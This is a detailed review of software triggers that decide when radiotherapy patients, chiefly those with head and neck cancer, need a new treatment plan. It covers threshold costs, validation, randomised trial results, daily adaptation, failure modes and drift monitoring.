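Any model that gives a score needs a threshold, and moving the threshold to miss fewer patients causes more false alarms. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding how much worse one error is than the other.

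The Lausanne group wrote its answer into the software. The version it selected had a penalty of 450 for a missed patient and 150 for a false alarm. If a model gave each patient a probability *p* of needing a re-plan, the rule that minimised the expected penalty would be to flag whenever

450 × p > 150 × (1 − p)

which is true when *p* is above 25%. The Lausanne model compares volumes with cut-offs and gives no probabilities, so this is only a way to see what the penalties imply.

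The 25% threshold came from comparing models, not from a considered judgement about patients. Flühmann and colleagues tried several pairs of penalties and ranked the resulting models by sensitivity, then specificity, then how early they flagged patients. Pairs of 300 and 150, which imply flagging above 33%, and 300 and 200, which imply 40%, gave the same sensitivity and specificity as the selected model, which was chosen because it flagged patients slightly earlier. The group explains that missing a patient should count for more than flagging an extra one, but none of the pairs it tried penalised a miss more than three times as heavily.

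Lee and colleagues used a standard statistical method that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This method implicitly sets how many false alarms count as much as one miss. With 31 high-benefit patients and 43 others, one miss counts as much as about 1.4 false alarms. If the prevalence were 9%, one miss would count as much as about ten false alarms.

A department might disagree with these weights enough not to use the model. The New York hospital re-planned everyone, which produced 43 low-benefit plans. Its model would have avoided 27 of them but missed five high-benefit patients. If a miss is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary re-plan, re-planning everyone is better than using the model at that threshold. If 9% of patients were high-benefit, a miss would have to be about 37 times as bad.

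Avoiding false alarms also takes staff time. In Calgary, Weppler and colleagues weighed the work of measuring patients on the treatment machine against the errors that measuring would prevent. Leaving the measurements out of the brainstem and spinal cord rule would have caused 13 more false alarms over 35 months. Taking the measurements would have required 275 hours of staff time, so on those figures the false alarms were the smaller burden.

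Workload can also determine how large a change in dose goes uncorrected. *Automatic adaptive radiotherapy triggering based on CBCT using deep learning*, on cancer of the oesophagus, recommends higher dose thresholds for offline re-planning than for online, to avoid unnecessary work. That may be sensible management, but patients' lungs are just as sensitive to radiation in departments that can only re-plan offline.

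Developers are poorly placed to set such weights alone. A department knows what an extra CT or a planner's day costs, and patients, who are the ones harmed by a miss, could say how many extra scans they would accept to lower their risk of a permanently dry mouth. A single weight for every miss is also too crude, because overdosing the spinal cord can cause paralysis, unlike giving a parotid a few extra gray. A professional society could set the most serious limits nationally, as the Dutch society did for proton therapy, and leave departments to adjust the rest to their staffing. Wang and Wang say developers should fix the threshold before independent testing, so they cannot choose whichever one looks best in the results.

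### Testing on new patients

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from another hospital. It can show whether the model depends on one scanner or one group of doctors. It can also show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients given a 30% probability need a new plan. *Protocol for the PROSECCA study* includes such a test of a model that predicts the outcomes of prostate radiotherapy, using data from a separate prospective UK study.

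Most of the re-planning models have had weaker tests. Weppler and colleagues tested theirs on the next 50 patients at the same centre, and the sum of sensitivity and specificity fell by an average of 0.12. Their simplified rules improved by 0.15 on the same patients, which suggests that chance has a large effect in so small a group. The rule for the brainstem and spinal cord caught every violation, but if 20% of the patients had one, it caught only ten, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. The oesophageal trigger was validated on 11 cases.

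A model's accuracy can also change during a course of treatment, and a single figure for the whole course would not show this. According to *Beyond Standard Radiotherapy*, one model that used features from CBCT scans predicted early volume changes with an accuracy of up to 0.90, which fell to 0.72 as treatment went on.

A prospective test can start in silent mode, in which the model runs on current patients and the software records its recommendations without showing them to staff. This would expose problems that tests on old data do not reveal. For example, the McGill software, like the Lausanne software, crops each scan to fit later scans, which would not exist yet in live use.

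Silent mode does not solve the label problem. If researchers compare the silent recommendations with what staff did, they are still measuring agreement with staff. A better reference would be a dose calculation for every patient, flagged or not, that several clinicians review without seeing the model's output. At a prevalence of 9%, researchers would need about 560 patients to include 50 who need a re-plan, which would take a department that treats 200 a year almost three years. If the model caught 45 of the 50, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

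A brief search up to October 2026 found no external validation or silent-mode test of the Lausanne, McGill or New York model, though it could have missed one. Among the head and neck triggers, the London alert has come closest to either kind of test, with a 2021 test on new patients at its own centre. Wang and Wang, who searched the literature up to July 2026, describe prospective evidence of patient benefit as limited, particularly for automated adaptation decisions.

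Once staff can see a model's flags, they may re-plan patients because the model flagged them. The model's accuracy, measured against their decisions, would then rise even if the model had not improved. To measure accuracy reliably, a department would have to keep calculating the dose for a random sample of patients, including some the model had not flagged.

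## Does re-planning more patients, or the right patients, improve outcomes?

A better trigger for re-planning helps patients only if the re-plans it prompts help them. Several groups have run randomised trials in head and neck cancer to test whether re-planning helps, and the results are mostly disappointing.

### Weekly re-planning against none

The cleanest test is ARTIX, a trial at 11 French centres whose full results appear in *Weekly Adaptive Radiotherapy vs Standard Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy for Improving Salivary Function* (2023). Between 2013 and 2018, researchers randomly assigned 132 patients with advanced throat cancer to either a new plan every week or the original plan throughout. A year after treatment, they stimulated each patient's saliva with paraffin and measured the flow.

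The re-planned patients produced an average of 630 mg of saliva per minute and the others 584 mg (P = 0.64). The standard deviation within each group was about 450 mg per minute, far larger than this difference. The April 2026 review *De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy* reports that 30% of re-planned patients and 35% of the others had a dry mouth at one year, and that weekly re-planning was not cost-effective. Two-year survival was 76.9% in both groups. Castelli, Benezery and colleagues (2022), in *Results of ARTIX phase III study*, found no significant difference in local control of the cancer or in the symptoms patients reported.

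One measure, the excretory function of the parotid glands, did improve. It averaged 48% in re-planned patients and 41% in the others (P = 0.02) on a scan that follows a radioactive tracer through the glands, but the patients did not notice a difference. This was one of many secondary measures, so the result may be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if re-planning had lowered the parotid dose.

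ARTIX was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned for 174 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptative Radiotherapy to Decrease Xerostomia in Oropharynx Carcinoma*. The published P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a quarter less saliva with re-planning to 40% more. Still, the observed difference in dry mouth was five percentage points, less than planning studies had suggested. Nuyts and colleagues cite earlier work by Castelli's group on 15 patients, in which weekly re-planning lowered the modelled risk of dry mouth by an average of 11 percentage points.

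### The other trials

The same 2026 review describes a trial in India in which 60 patients had either one new plan mid-course or none. At six months, 30% of the re-planned patients and 50% of the others had severe dry mouth, but the share with at least moderate dryness did not differ. The review gives a P value of 0.0149 for severe dry mouth, but 9 of 30 patients against 15 of 30 would give a P value between 0.1 and 0.2, so the published figure probably comes from a different comparison.

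DARTBOARD, at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, tested re-planning at every session in 50 patients. UT Southwestern's *DARTBOARD Clinical Trial* reports moderate or worse skin reactions in 8% of the adapted group and 31% of the standard group. The 2026 review lists no other significant differences. The adapted group also had a smaller safety margin around the target, 1 mm instead of 5 mm according to OncLive's *Daily Adaptive Radiotherapy Delivers Improved Efficacy and Safety Outcomes in HNSCC* (2023). A smaller margin means less irradiated skin, so the trial can't separate the effect of re-planning from that of the margin. In practice the two go together, because staff can shrink the margin safely only if they correct for the day's anatomy.

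ARTFORCE also combined two changes, re-planning treatment at fraction 10 and redistributing the dose within the tumour so that different parts received between 64 and 84 Gy. de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues (2026) report five-year results for 221 patients in *Acute and long-term toxicity profiles and final oncologic outcomes*. The cancer returned in the throat or neck at a 22% lower rate in the adapted group, but the confidence interval runs from 55% lower to 36% higher. Severe narrowing of the throat affected 4% of the adapted group and none of the standard group. *Comparing adaptive and dose redistributed radiotherapy* (2025) found similar quality of life in both groups.

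Non-randomised studies have found better results. A review of adaptive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer cites a series of 317 patients at the University of California, Davis, where clinicians chose 51 for re-planning. After two years, cancer in the throat and neck was under control in 88% of those patients and 79% of the rest. But clinicians may have re-planned patients because their tumours were shrinking quickly, and such patients would probably have done better even without re-planning. All the local failures among re-planned patients were inside the region meant to receive the full dose, which suggests that those tumours resisted the radiation.

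### Did the trials include too many patients who could not benefit?

*De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy* attributes the weak results largely to a lack of patient selection. On this view, most trial patients had little to gain from a new plan, and including them diluted a real benefit for a few.

A benefit limited to some patients could produce the percentages reported for ARTIX. Suppose a quarter of patients have a 50% risk of dry mouth on the old plan and a 30% risk with new plans, while everyone else has a 30% risk either way. The average risk is then 35% without re-planning and 30% with it, as reported for ARTIX. A trial would need about 2,700 unselected patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but about 180 would be enough if researchers could recruit only the quarter who benefit.

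The same percentages would fit a small benefit for everyone, or none for anyone. Dilution requires a large benefit in a few patients, and whether that is plausible depends on how steeply the risk of dry mouth rises with dose. Under the Dutch formula described earlier, lowering a patient's risk from 50% to 30% would take a reduction of about 16 Gy in the average dose to the contralateral parotid. The largest parotid reduction in the 15-patient planning study was 12.2 Gy. Under the doubtful formula printed in the New York paper, the same drop in risk would take a quite achievable reduction of 3 Gy to each gland. Dilution can therefore explain ARTIX only if the glands are more sensitive to small dose changes than the Dutch data suggest, or if much of the benefit comes from organs that neither formula includes, such as the submandibular glands.

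Even if the dilution argument is right, a model could improve outcomes only to a limited extent. Staff in ARTIX gave new plans to everyone in the weekly re-planning group, including every patient who stood to gain. If unnecessary re-plans do no harm, a perfect trigger could not have prevented more dry mouth than weekly re-planning did, which was about five fewer cases per 100 patients (confidence interval from 21 fewer to 11 more). At best, it could have achieved the same result with far fewer plans. The gain over ordinary practice would be smaller still, because clinicians already re-plan some patients, while the standard group in ARTIX had no new plans.

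This ceiling applies to dry mouth after throat cancer. It provides little information about the rare patient whose spinal cord dose rises well above the limit. No ethics committee would let researchers leave such a patient on the old plan, so re-planning has to be justified by dose rather than trial results.

### What a trial of selection would randomise

Researchers could test whether a model picks the right patients by repeating the ARTIX comparison, scoring every patient with the model, and hiding the scores from staff. If the model works, re-planning should mainly benefit the patients it flagged. The ARTIX centres might be able to run this test on existing data if they kept enough scans from both groups.

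It is harder to establish whether a model picks patients better than clinicians do. A trial could randomise patients to model-led or clinician-led re-planning, but most patients would get the same treatment under either policy, which would again dilute any difference in outcomes. Suppose 15% of all patients would get a new plan under the model-led policy but not under the clinician-led one, and the new plan lowers their risk by 20 percentage points. The two groups' overall risk would then differ by three points, and the trial would need about 7,500 patients.

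A more efficient trial would have the model and the clinicians assess every patient independently, and randomise only the patients for whom their assessments differ. Under the same assumptions, researchers would have to screen about 1,200 patients to find 180 to randomise, and they would have to exclude anyone in obvious danger. A department might also be uncomfortable telling patients that the software's assessment differs from its staff's, though that would be an honest description of the uncertainty.

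The newer trials described here test adaptation itself, not ways of selecting patients for it. *Reducing Salivary Toxicity with Adaptive Radiotherapy (ReSTART)* (2024) describes a phase III trial, under way in 2024, that compares adaptive with conventional treatment. A Toronto trial, which received ethics approval in July 2025, randomises patients to therapist-led daily adaptation or standard care. Its outcomes include salivary flow and patients' own reports, according to ISRCTN's *A study testing a more precise type of radiotherapy*. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) describes a Zurich study of weekly MRI-guided adaptation in 49 patients, with no randomised control group. The April 2026 review still called for randomised trials that use complication probabilities to recruit the patients most likely to benefit.

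### Earlier warning, fewer re-plans, less work

Developers also claim benefits that don't depend on better outcomes, such as earlier warning. The Lausanne model's early flags might allow clinicians to act eight sessions sooner. If a parotid is receiving 0.1 Gy too much at each session, that would spare it 0.8 Gy, which lowers the risk of dry mouth by about one percentage point under the Dutch formula.

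Early warning of a re-plan may help the department more than it helps the gland. Soisson, Guerrieri and colleagues (2019), in *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy special debate*, describe how an unexpected re-plan disrupts other work because it often has to take priority over other patients' plans. Staff may also rush the planning and the checks to avoid delivering too many sessions on a plan that may no longer be valid. A week's notice could therefore plausibly make re-planning safer even if the dose hardly changed, but the model studies did not measure this.

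Whether a model reduces the number of re-plans depends on how many patients the department already re-plans. The New York model would have reduced the number only because that hospital re-plans everyone. In a department that re-plans one patient in ten, acting on every flag from the Lausanne model would roughly double the number of re-plans. Staff save reviewing time only if they stop looking at the scans that the model has cleared.

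Software could make re-planning decisions more consistent between centres, because it gives the same answer to the same measurements wherever it runs. But two hospitals that each trained a model on their own department's decisions, as Lausanne and McGill did, would preserve their differences. A shared model would remove those differences only if both hospitals also used the same threshold, took scans at similar intervals and acted on the flags in the same way. The Eindhoven observers described earlier agreed more often after they had written common guidelines, which takes much less work than validating a model.

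### Re-planning everyone once

A department could avoid the selection problem by giving every patient one scheduled re-plan. Soisson and colleagues debated this proposal in two teams, each with an oncologist, a physicist and a biologist.

The team in favour argued that one or two re-plans mid-course achieve most of the improvement in dose. A small series cited by Nuyts and colleagues supports this. In its 13 patients, three re-plans lowered the average parotid dose by 3.1 Gy and six lowered it by 3.3 Gy. Staff could schedule the work in advance, and the oncologist could compare the two plans and keep the old one if the new one was no better. The department would also build records of who benefits, including patients whom clinicians would never have picked.

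The opponents replied that this would waste effort on patients with little to gain, such as those with early cancer of the vocal cords, where the treated volume is small. They said nobody had established the right time to re-plan, and warned that a smaller target drawn around a shrunken tumour could leave microscopic disease untreated. They wanted a model, "an intelligent program", to analyse every patient's plan and images and decide whether re-planning was necessary. Until that was widely available, they would rely on clinical judgement.

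A department that treats 200 head and neck patients a year and re-plans 10% of them would go from 20 re-plans to 200 if it re-planned every patient once. Some departments could fit this into their existing work more easily. Lee and colleagues, in New York, describe treatment in two phases, typically 15 sessions followed by a 20-session boost to a smaller region, with the new plan made between the two. The new plan can therefore still affect more than half of the course. But a single date won't suit every patient, and somebody still has to notice a patient who starts losing weight in week 5.

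### Re-planning at every session

Daily online adaptation goes further by producing a new plan at every session. At Saarland University Medical Center in Homburg, Germany, the treatment system calculates the dose on the day's anatomy for both the original plan and a re-optimised one, and a clinician picks between them. Clinicians there chose the new plan in 947 of 950 sessions, so in practice they have little left to decide about whether to re-plan.

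Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and Auerbach (2025), in *Daily online adaptation enhances target coverage in prostate cancer radiotherapy*, compared doses from the adapted and original plans for 422 sessions in 43 patients. The adapted plan met the coverage goals for all three target regions in 418 sessions. The original plan met them in 41% to 84% of sessions, depending on the region. Doses to healthy organs changed little.

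Part of that gap comes from how staff drew the prostate. They used MRI to help outline it on the planning CT but did not always refer to the MRI at the treatment machine, where the outline often came out larger. The original plan then appears to miss tissue that nobody had asked it to treat. To limit this problem, the researchers excluded 555 of the 980 sessions, those in which the prostate's volume differed by more than 15% between the two scans. They analysed these sessions separately:

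| Prostate outline at the session, compared with the planning CT | Original plan covered the prostate and its narrow margin | Original plan covered the wider region around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 15% smaller | 97% of sessions | 86% |
| Within 15% | 81% | 41% |
| More than 15% larger | 24% | 2% |

The adapted plan covered both regions in at least 97% of sessions in every row, as expected, because the software had just optimised it for the same outlines. The original plan's score depends so heavily on the size of the outline that even the middle row probably overstates the benefit. Some of the outline's growth may be real swelling, but the comparison can't show how much. It also includes no patient outcomes.

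The patient's anatomy keeps changing while the system adapts the plan. Malygina, Auerbach and colleagues (2025) studied these changes in a second paper, *Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy*, using a further scan taken 15 to 20 minutes after the first, just before the beam came on. In the eight patients studied, the bladder had grown by an average of 20 to 131 ml. The adapted plan still covered the target better than the original plan would have. For most measures, at most 5% of sessions met the goal on the first scan and missed it on the second, usually because gas had moved in the bowel.

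For head and neck patients, the main demand of re-planning at every session is on doctors' time. In DARTBOARD, UT Southwestern reports that the physician spent an average of 22 minutes at the console at each session. Over 35 sessions, that is nearly 13 hours per patient. Treating 200 patients a year would take about 2,600 hours, more than one full-time doctor could work. Few departments could offer that to everyone, so someone would have to choose, before the first session, which patients get a place on the adaptive machine. Models that predict re-planning from the planning scan might help with that choice.

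### When a new plan takes two minutes

Automation could change these calculations. *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent*, a July 2026 preprint by Pan, Luca and colleagues, describes a system that goes from the day's CBCT to a proposed dose in under two minutes. A language model interprets the clinician's typed request and selects the steps the case needs, from reusing the old plan to making a synthetic CT, redrawing the contours and predicting a new dose distribution. The clinician still decides whether to re-plan. In the head and neck example, the clinician first asks whether the original plan is still acceptable, looks at the aligned images, and then asks for a new plan.

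Medical physicists rated 93% to 99% of the system's X-ray plans as clinically acceptable, depending on the part of the body, and 48% to 72% were at least comparable to the plans staff had made by hand. The system does much worse on poor scans, and Pan and colleagues say it needs testing at other institutions. It also predicts a dose without fully working out how the machine would deliver it, so producing a plan that staff could use would take longer than two minutes.

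If systems like this mature, choosing which patients to re-plan will matter less. Departments have to reserve re-plans for the patients most likely to benefit when each one takes days of staff time. If a re-plan took only minutes of computing, staff could make one for any patient who might have changed and compare it with the old plan, so even a very accurate trigger would save them little work.

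The checking would not shrink in the same way. *De-escalation of head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy* says that an oncologist and a physicist still have to review and approve every adapted plan. A department that re-planned 200 patients at each of 35 sessions would have 7,000 plans a year to approve, compared with about 220 if it re-planned one patient in ten. The physicists rated a plan unacceptable if it broke at least one dose limit the original plan had met. At the reported rates of 1% to 7%, reviewers would have to catch 70 to 490 unacceptable plans of the 7,000 each year.

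## How can an algorithmic trigger miss a patient, and would anyone notice?

Reviewers can reject a bad new plan, but when a trigger fails to flag a patient who needs re-planning, they have nothing to review and treatment continues as usual. The failure can occur at any step from the day's scan to the email that carries the flag. Several of the errors described below grow as the patient's body changes more, so they are most likely in the patients the trigger is meant to find.

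### Scans and outlines

A cropped scan tends to result in no flag for a patient who needs one. The Lausanne model measures the neck inside a box whose height depends on the patient's shortest scan, so one cropped scan shortens the box on every other day too. If the patient is losing tissue low in the neck, the shorter box may leave out that region.

Poor image quality can make a trigger miss a patient who needs re-planning or flag one who doesn't. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) describes CBCTs degraded by gas pockets and by the boards that position the patient. Differences in shoulder position between scans can also prevent an alert, as in most of the London alert's misses.

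Errors in the skin outline can also make the neck look smaller or larger than it is. If the outline cuts into tissue, the neck looks smaller and the model may raise a false alarm. If it includes something other than tissue, the neck looks larger. The most worrying case would be software that mistook the mask for skin. As the patient lost weight, a gap would open under the mask, but the measured volume would barely change. Flühmann and colleagues list poor outlines among the likely causes of failure, along with margins that include part of the shoulders.

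### Changes that don't reach the skin

A perfect skin outline can still miss a change inside the neck, because the structures that matter are small compared with the neck. Take a round lymph node 3 cm across, about 14 ml in volume. If it shrinks by 70%, as tumours did in one of the studies described earlier, it loses 10 ml. That is 0.5% of a 2,000 ml neck, below the Lausanne threshold of 2.11%, or 42 ml. Even the 0.5% would show only if the skin sank in to fill the space. A parotid gland that moves a few millimetres towards the high-dose region without shrinking may not change the outer volume at all.

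Most patients whose tumours shrink also lose weight, so their body outline often changes too. A patient is at risk of being missed if they keep their weight, perhaps because of a feeding tube, while the tumour shrinks quickly.

The Lausanne model also cannot flag swelling, because all three of its thresholds are negative and a neck that grows never meets them. Two of the 20 re-planned patients in London had swelling. Swelling can hide tissue loss too. For example, a patient who loses 3% of neck volume and gains 2% from swelling has a measured change of only −1%.

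### Registration errors and the Leiden comparison

Triggers that recalculate the dose take account of the inside of the neck, but most depend on deformable registration. If the software warps the planning CT too little, the contours stay close to their original positions, the dose looks close to plan, and no flag appears. If it warps a contour too far, for example by dragging the edge of the target volume into air, it causes a false alarm.

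Staff cannot always check the registration by eye as they can a contour. Balaji and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Ethos, a commercial system for online adaptation. On machines without a newer imaging upgrade, users could not inspect the registration behind the dose calculation, so an error could enter the new plan unnoticed. The review also lists major anatomical change as a high-risk cause of poor synthetic CTs.

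The Leiden study gives an idea of how large contour errors can be. Warmerdam and colleagues compared the target contours their software had warped onto the CBCT with contours drawn by hand on the new CT. The average overlap score (Dice) was 0.82, which for two outlines of equal size means that 18% of each lies outside the other. On average, 95% of the distances between the two surfaces were within 5.8 mm, more than the 4 mm safety margin the Brussels team used. The researchers considered this agreement acceptable. Not all of the mismatch comes from software error, since the two scans were taken at different times and two doctors would not draw identical contours.

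The software then applied several criteria, one of which required at least 98% of the target without its safety margin to receive 95% of the prescribed dose. Nine of the 15 patients failed that test, and five failed a similar one for the target with its margin. No patient exceeded the limits for average or maximum dose to an organ at risk, so every flag was for the dose to the target.

The software missed three of the 15 patients whom staff had re-planned (20%, 95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). Badly warped contours could explain the misses, but staff may also have re-planned for reasons that dose criteria do not capture, such as a loose mask. The study included only these 15 patients, so it could not measure false alarms, and software that flagged every patient would have caught all 15.

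### How dose errors add up

The uncertainty of 1% to 5% per step that Malone gave at the ESTRO congress applies to steps such as converting brightness to density, making the synthetic CT, and fitting the contours and the dose to grids of different sizes. If five steps each have an error of 3% and the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the combined error is

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 3 × √5 ≈ 6.7%

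Malone compares this kind of uncertainty with a long-standing recommendation by the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements that the delivered dose should be accurate to within 5% overall. The combined uncertainty from five such steps would exceed 5%, even before accounting for any change in the patient's anatomy.

The square-root rule applies only to independent random errors. Malone distinguishes these from systematic errors, which push the result the same way each time and which a department should find and remove. Five systematic errors of 3% in the same direction would combine to give an error of about 16%.

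Taking more scans reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose the true dose to a patient's target has fallen by 5%, and the department reviews any calculated fall of more than 3%. Suppose also that random error in each day's calculation has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. The table gives the chance that the calculated fall is too small to trigger a review.

| Errors in the calculation | One scan | Average of 20 scans |
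| --- | --- | --- |
| Random only | 38% | 9% |
| Random, plus a constant 3-point overestimate of the dose | 56% | 75% |

With the constant overestimate, averaging brings the calculated fall to around 2%, which makes a miss more likely. A constant underestimate would cause false alarms in one patient after another, and staff would probably soon ask why.

Measured errors can be much smaller than Malone's range suggests. Chen, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Feasibility of CBCT‐based dose with a patient‐specific stepwise HU‐to‐density curve*, recalculated plans on CBCTs from the University of Maryland. In the ten head and neck patients, the dose reaching 95% of the target differed from the plan by an average of 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.7%. But the scans came from the first day of treatment, and the researchers excluded anyone whose outer contour had changed by more than 1 cm. These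 choices sensibly isolate errors caused by image brightness, but they mean the study provides little evidence of accuracy in patients who have lost a lot of weight.

They also tested 12 head and neck patients whom staff had re-planned after weight loss. The change in near-maximum dose on the CBCT correlated closely with the change on a new CT (0.93, where 1 is perfect). But the correlation would have been the same if every CBCT dose had been 3% too high, because correlation does not detect a constant offset.

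### Unusual patients and arbitrary thresholds

A model may also fail on a patient unlike those used to develop it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* warns that contouring models can fail on uncommon anatomy and poor images. A re-planning model might likewise fail on a neck reconstructed after surgery, either missing a needed re-plan or flagging an unnecessary one. The 21 patients in Lausanne can have included very few such cases.

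The thresholds can cause misses even when every measurement is right, as with the patient whose slow, steady loss never meets the Lausanne trend condition. The Lausanne model flags a patient only when all three conditions are met, so an error in any one of them can prevent a correct flag.

Chen and colleagues calculated that seven of their 12 patients could have avoided a new plan if staff had acted only on changes above 3%. They call the 3% threshold arbitrary and say the criterion should depend on clinical need. Malone doubts that any single threshold could separate real change from calculation error at every hospital, because each department's chain of software has its own errors.

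### A flag that nobody acts on

Even when a model flags the right patient, the department can fail to adapt the plan, which leaves the patient no better off than if the model had missed them. The alert email may go to a doctor who is on leave, or everyone may assume that someone else has booked the CT.

Incident reports from online adaptation show how easily staff can overlook a recorded change. Forghani, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, reviewed 41 reports from two centres, five of them about patients treated with an arm in the wrong position. In the example they describe, the planners had decided that a patient's left arm should be raised for treatment, although it had been down for the planning scan. They recorded this in a worksheet, and the plan report included an image of the beams entering from the left. On the day of treatment,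 the arm stayed down despite both records. The extra dose was small, and the physician changed nothing.

Even a finished re-plan may not reach the patient. Balaji and colleagues' catalogue includes a case in which staff deliver the old plan instead of the new one, with a reported risk score of four out of five for both likelihood and severity.

An ignored flag is the easiest of the failures described here to find afterwards, because the software has a record of it. A department can compare the flags with its list of reviews, re-scans and new plans, and look into any flag that has no response after a day or two.

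### What incident reports leave out

Published incident data contain almost nothing about missed adaptations. Balaji and colleagues searched two large reporting systems for incidents in online adaptive radiotherapy and found none in SAFRON and two in RO-ILS. The 41 reports that Forghani and colleagues reviewed include cases of organs that had moved into the high-dose region, patients positioned more than 5 cm out of place, and poor automatic contours. None describes a trigger failing to flag a patient who needed a new plan.

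This is weak evidence of safety. All of these reports concern online adaptation, where staff look at the anatomy and the dose at every session, so they would not cover the offline triggers discussed here. Incident reports also include only problems that somebody noticed.

Reporting rates are also low. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a department that logged 34 reports about treatment delivery in 58,313 sessions. For courses of 35 sessions, that is about one report per 50 patients for delivery problems of every kind. In Singapore, the plan failed for one of the 15 patients left on the old plan. If failed plans are nearly that common elsewhere, incident systems are probably not recording them.

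Departments also try to anticipate errors with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Staff list what could go wrong at each step and usually score how likely, severe and hard to detect each failure would be. Balaji and colleagues combined 11 such analyses of online adaptation and found 300 distinct failures, 49.6% of them ranked as high risk. Human and procedural errors accounted for 144 failures and contouring for 124, with some overlap between categories.

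The review ranked failures by likelihood and severity but not by how easily they could be detected, because the original studies used different scales. This makes the ranking less useful for judging silent misses, whose main danger is that they are hard to detect. The scores are also partly subjective. Centres new to online adaptation often rated a large share of failures as high risk, while experienced centres tended to rate the same events lower. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* states that an analysis done before a department has experience relies on imagination and estimates. The Würzburg team therefore logged every irregularity that its quality checks detected in the first year, though such a log omits anything the checks missed.

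### Staff see the false alarms

Missed patients are harder to notice than false alarms, because a false alarm leads someone to review the patient and find that the plan is still good, while nobody has a reason to review a patient the trigger missed.

Suppose a department treats 200 head and neck patients a year, 20 of whom need a new plan, and uses a model with the sensitivity and specificity reported in Lausanne. Over the year, the model would raise about 25 false alarms and miss one or two patients who needed a new plan. Staff would see the false alarms but might not know about the misses, so they may well decide that the model flags too many patients and make the threshold stricter. The model would then miss more patients, but it would seem to staff to have improved because there would be fewer false alarms.

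Therapists might still catch a missed patient during positioning, if they continue to look for change. The patient's later symptoms are unlikely to reveal the error. In the ARTIX trial, about a third of patients had a dry mouth a year after treatment, whether or not they had been re-planned, so one more case would give nobody reason to suspect that the algorithm had failed to flag the patient.

### Drift after an upgrade

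A model that works when a department installs it can get worse later, a problem known as drift. The clearest radiotherapy example in this literature comes from automatic contouring at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. Over six months, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025, *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*) collected 3,093 pairs of contours, each containing the automatic contour and the version the clinician approved.

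They plotted the difference between the two versions on control charts, which factories use to spot a process going wrong. The software raised an alarm in three situations:

- A contour fell outside the normal range on at least three of four measures of agreement.
- Nine contours in a row fell on the same side of the usual value.
- Six in a row showed steadily rising or steadily falling agreement.

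Fifteen weeks into the project, the hospital upgraded its planning software. Before the upgrade, the charts had shown no lasting shifts for the humerus, the upper arm bone. Afterwards they showed four, and the average moved outside the control limits. Clinicians also noticed the decline in their daily work. The same upgrade improved the heart contours, which needed large corrections less often.

The planning software was RayStation, and the Lausanne model also runs in it. The Eindhoven result is a good reason to check whether an upgrade would disturb the skin outlines that model needs, though it does not show that one would.

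A department could not copy this method unchanged for a re-planning trigger. In Eindhoven, a clinician reviews every contour and corrects it where necessary, so every patient provides a comparison between the software's contour and the clinician's. With a trigger, no clinician makes an equivalent correction for the patients it leaves unflagged. Even in Eindhoven, van Acht and colleagues could not be sure that a small correction meant the contour was accurate, because staff who trust the software too much also correct it less.

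Radiologists have a similar problem. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, says that departments cannot measure an AI tool's sensitivity and specificity in real time. It suggests recording what the input data look like when the tool is installed and watching for changes, because new equipment, new protocols and a changing patient population can reduce its accuracy.

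The department could also track the share of patients that a re-planning trigger flags. The Lausanne model would flag about 22% of patients in the department of 200 described above. If a fault halved that share, however, staff would need three to six months of patient data to be reasonably sure that the fall was not due to chance.

### Checks for each failure

| Failure | Main check |
| --- | --- |
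| Poor or cropped scan | Software rejects the scan and tells staff that the patient has no score |
| Wrong skin outline or organ contour | A therapist looks at the outline, especially after a sudden jump in volume |
| Wrong registration | Staff inspect the warped scan, or use a second method on a sample of patients |
| Dose error | The department measures its own errors before use, including in patients who have changed |
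| Unusual patient | Staff exclude the patient from the model and review the scans themselves |
| Badly set threshold | Staff audit patients the model did not flag |
| Flag not acted on | The flag stays open, with a named person and a deadline, until someone records a decision |

In the published Lausanne model, a result of zero means that the software found no need for a new plan. If the display also shows no flag when the software rejects a scan it cannot process, staff will wrongly assume that the scan was assessed and no new plan was needed. A trigger should give one of three results: flag, no flag, or not assessed.

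Current guidance treats testing at the local hospital as essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), endorsed by the main American and European physics societies, covers the whole life of a system, from deciding whether the hospital needs it to taking it out of use. It recommends that medical physicists introduce AI with the same rigour as a new CT scanner or treatment technique. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) gives advice on building, testing and reporting AI models in radiotherapy. The American Society for Radiation Oncology has set up a task force to recommend how departments should commission and monitor AI tools, according to ASTROnews' *Spring Issue, Vol 29, No. 2* (2026).

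This guidance covers AI in general, so a department would have to work out how it applies to a re-planning trigger. A model card, a standard form describing a model's training data, test results and limits, is a useful starting point. *AID-RT* provides a version for radiotherapy. For the Lausanne model, the card would have to show how few patients the developers used, and that all of them came from one hospital and one type of machine. A physicist at another hospital could tell from that alone that the model needs a local test.

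The local test should include patients with large anatomical changes, whom Chen and colleagues left out when they measured accuracy. It should also repeat the whole calculation as the department will run it. Wang and Wang point out that methods of correcting a CBCT for dose calculation deal with different sources of error and are not interchangeable, so a test of one method does not show whether another is accurate.

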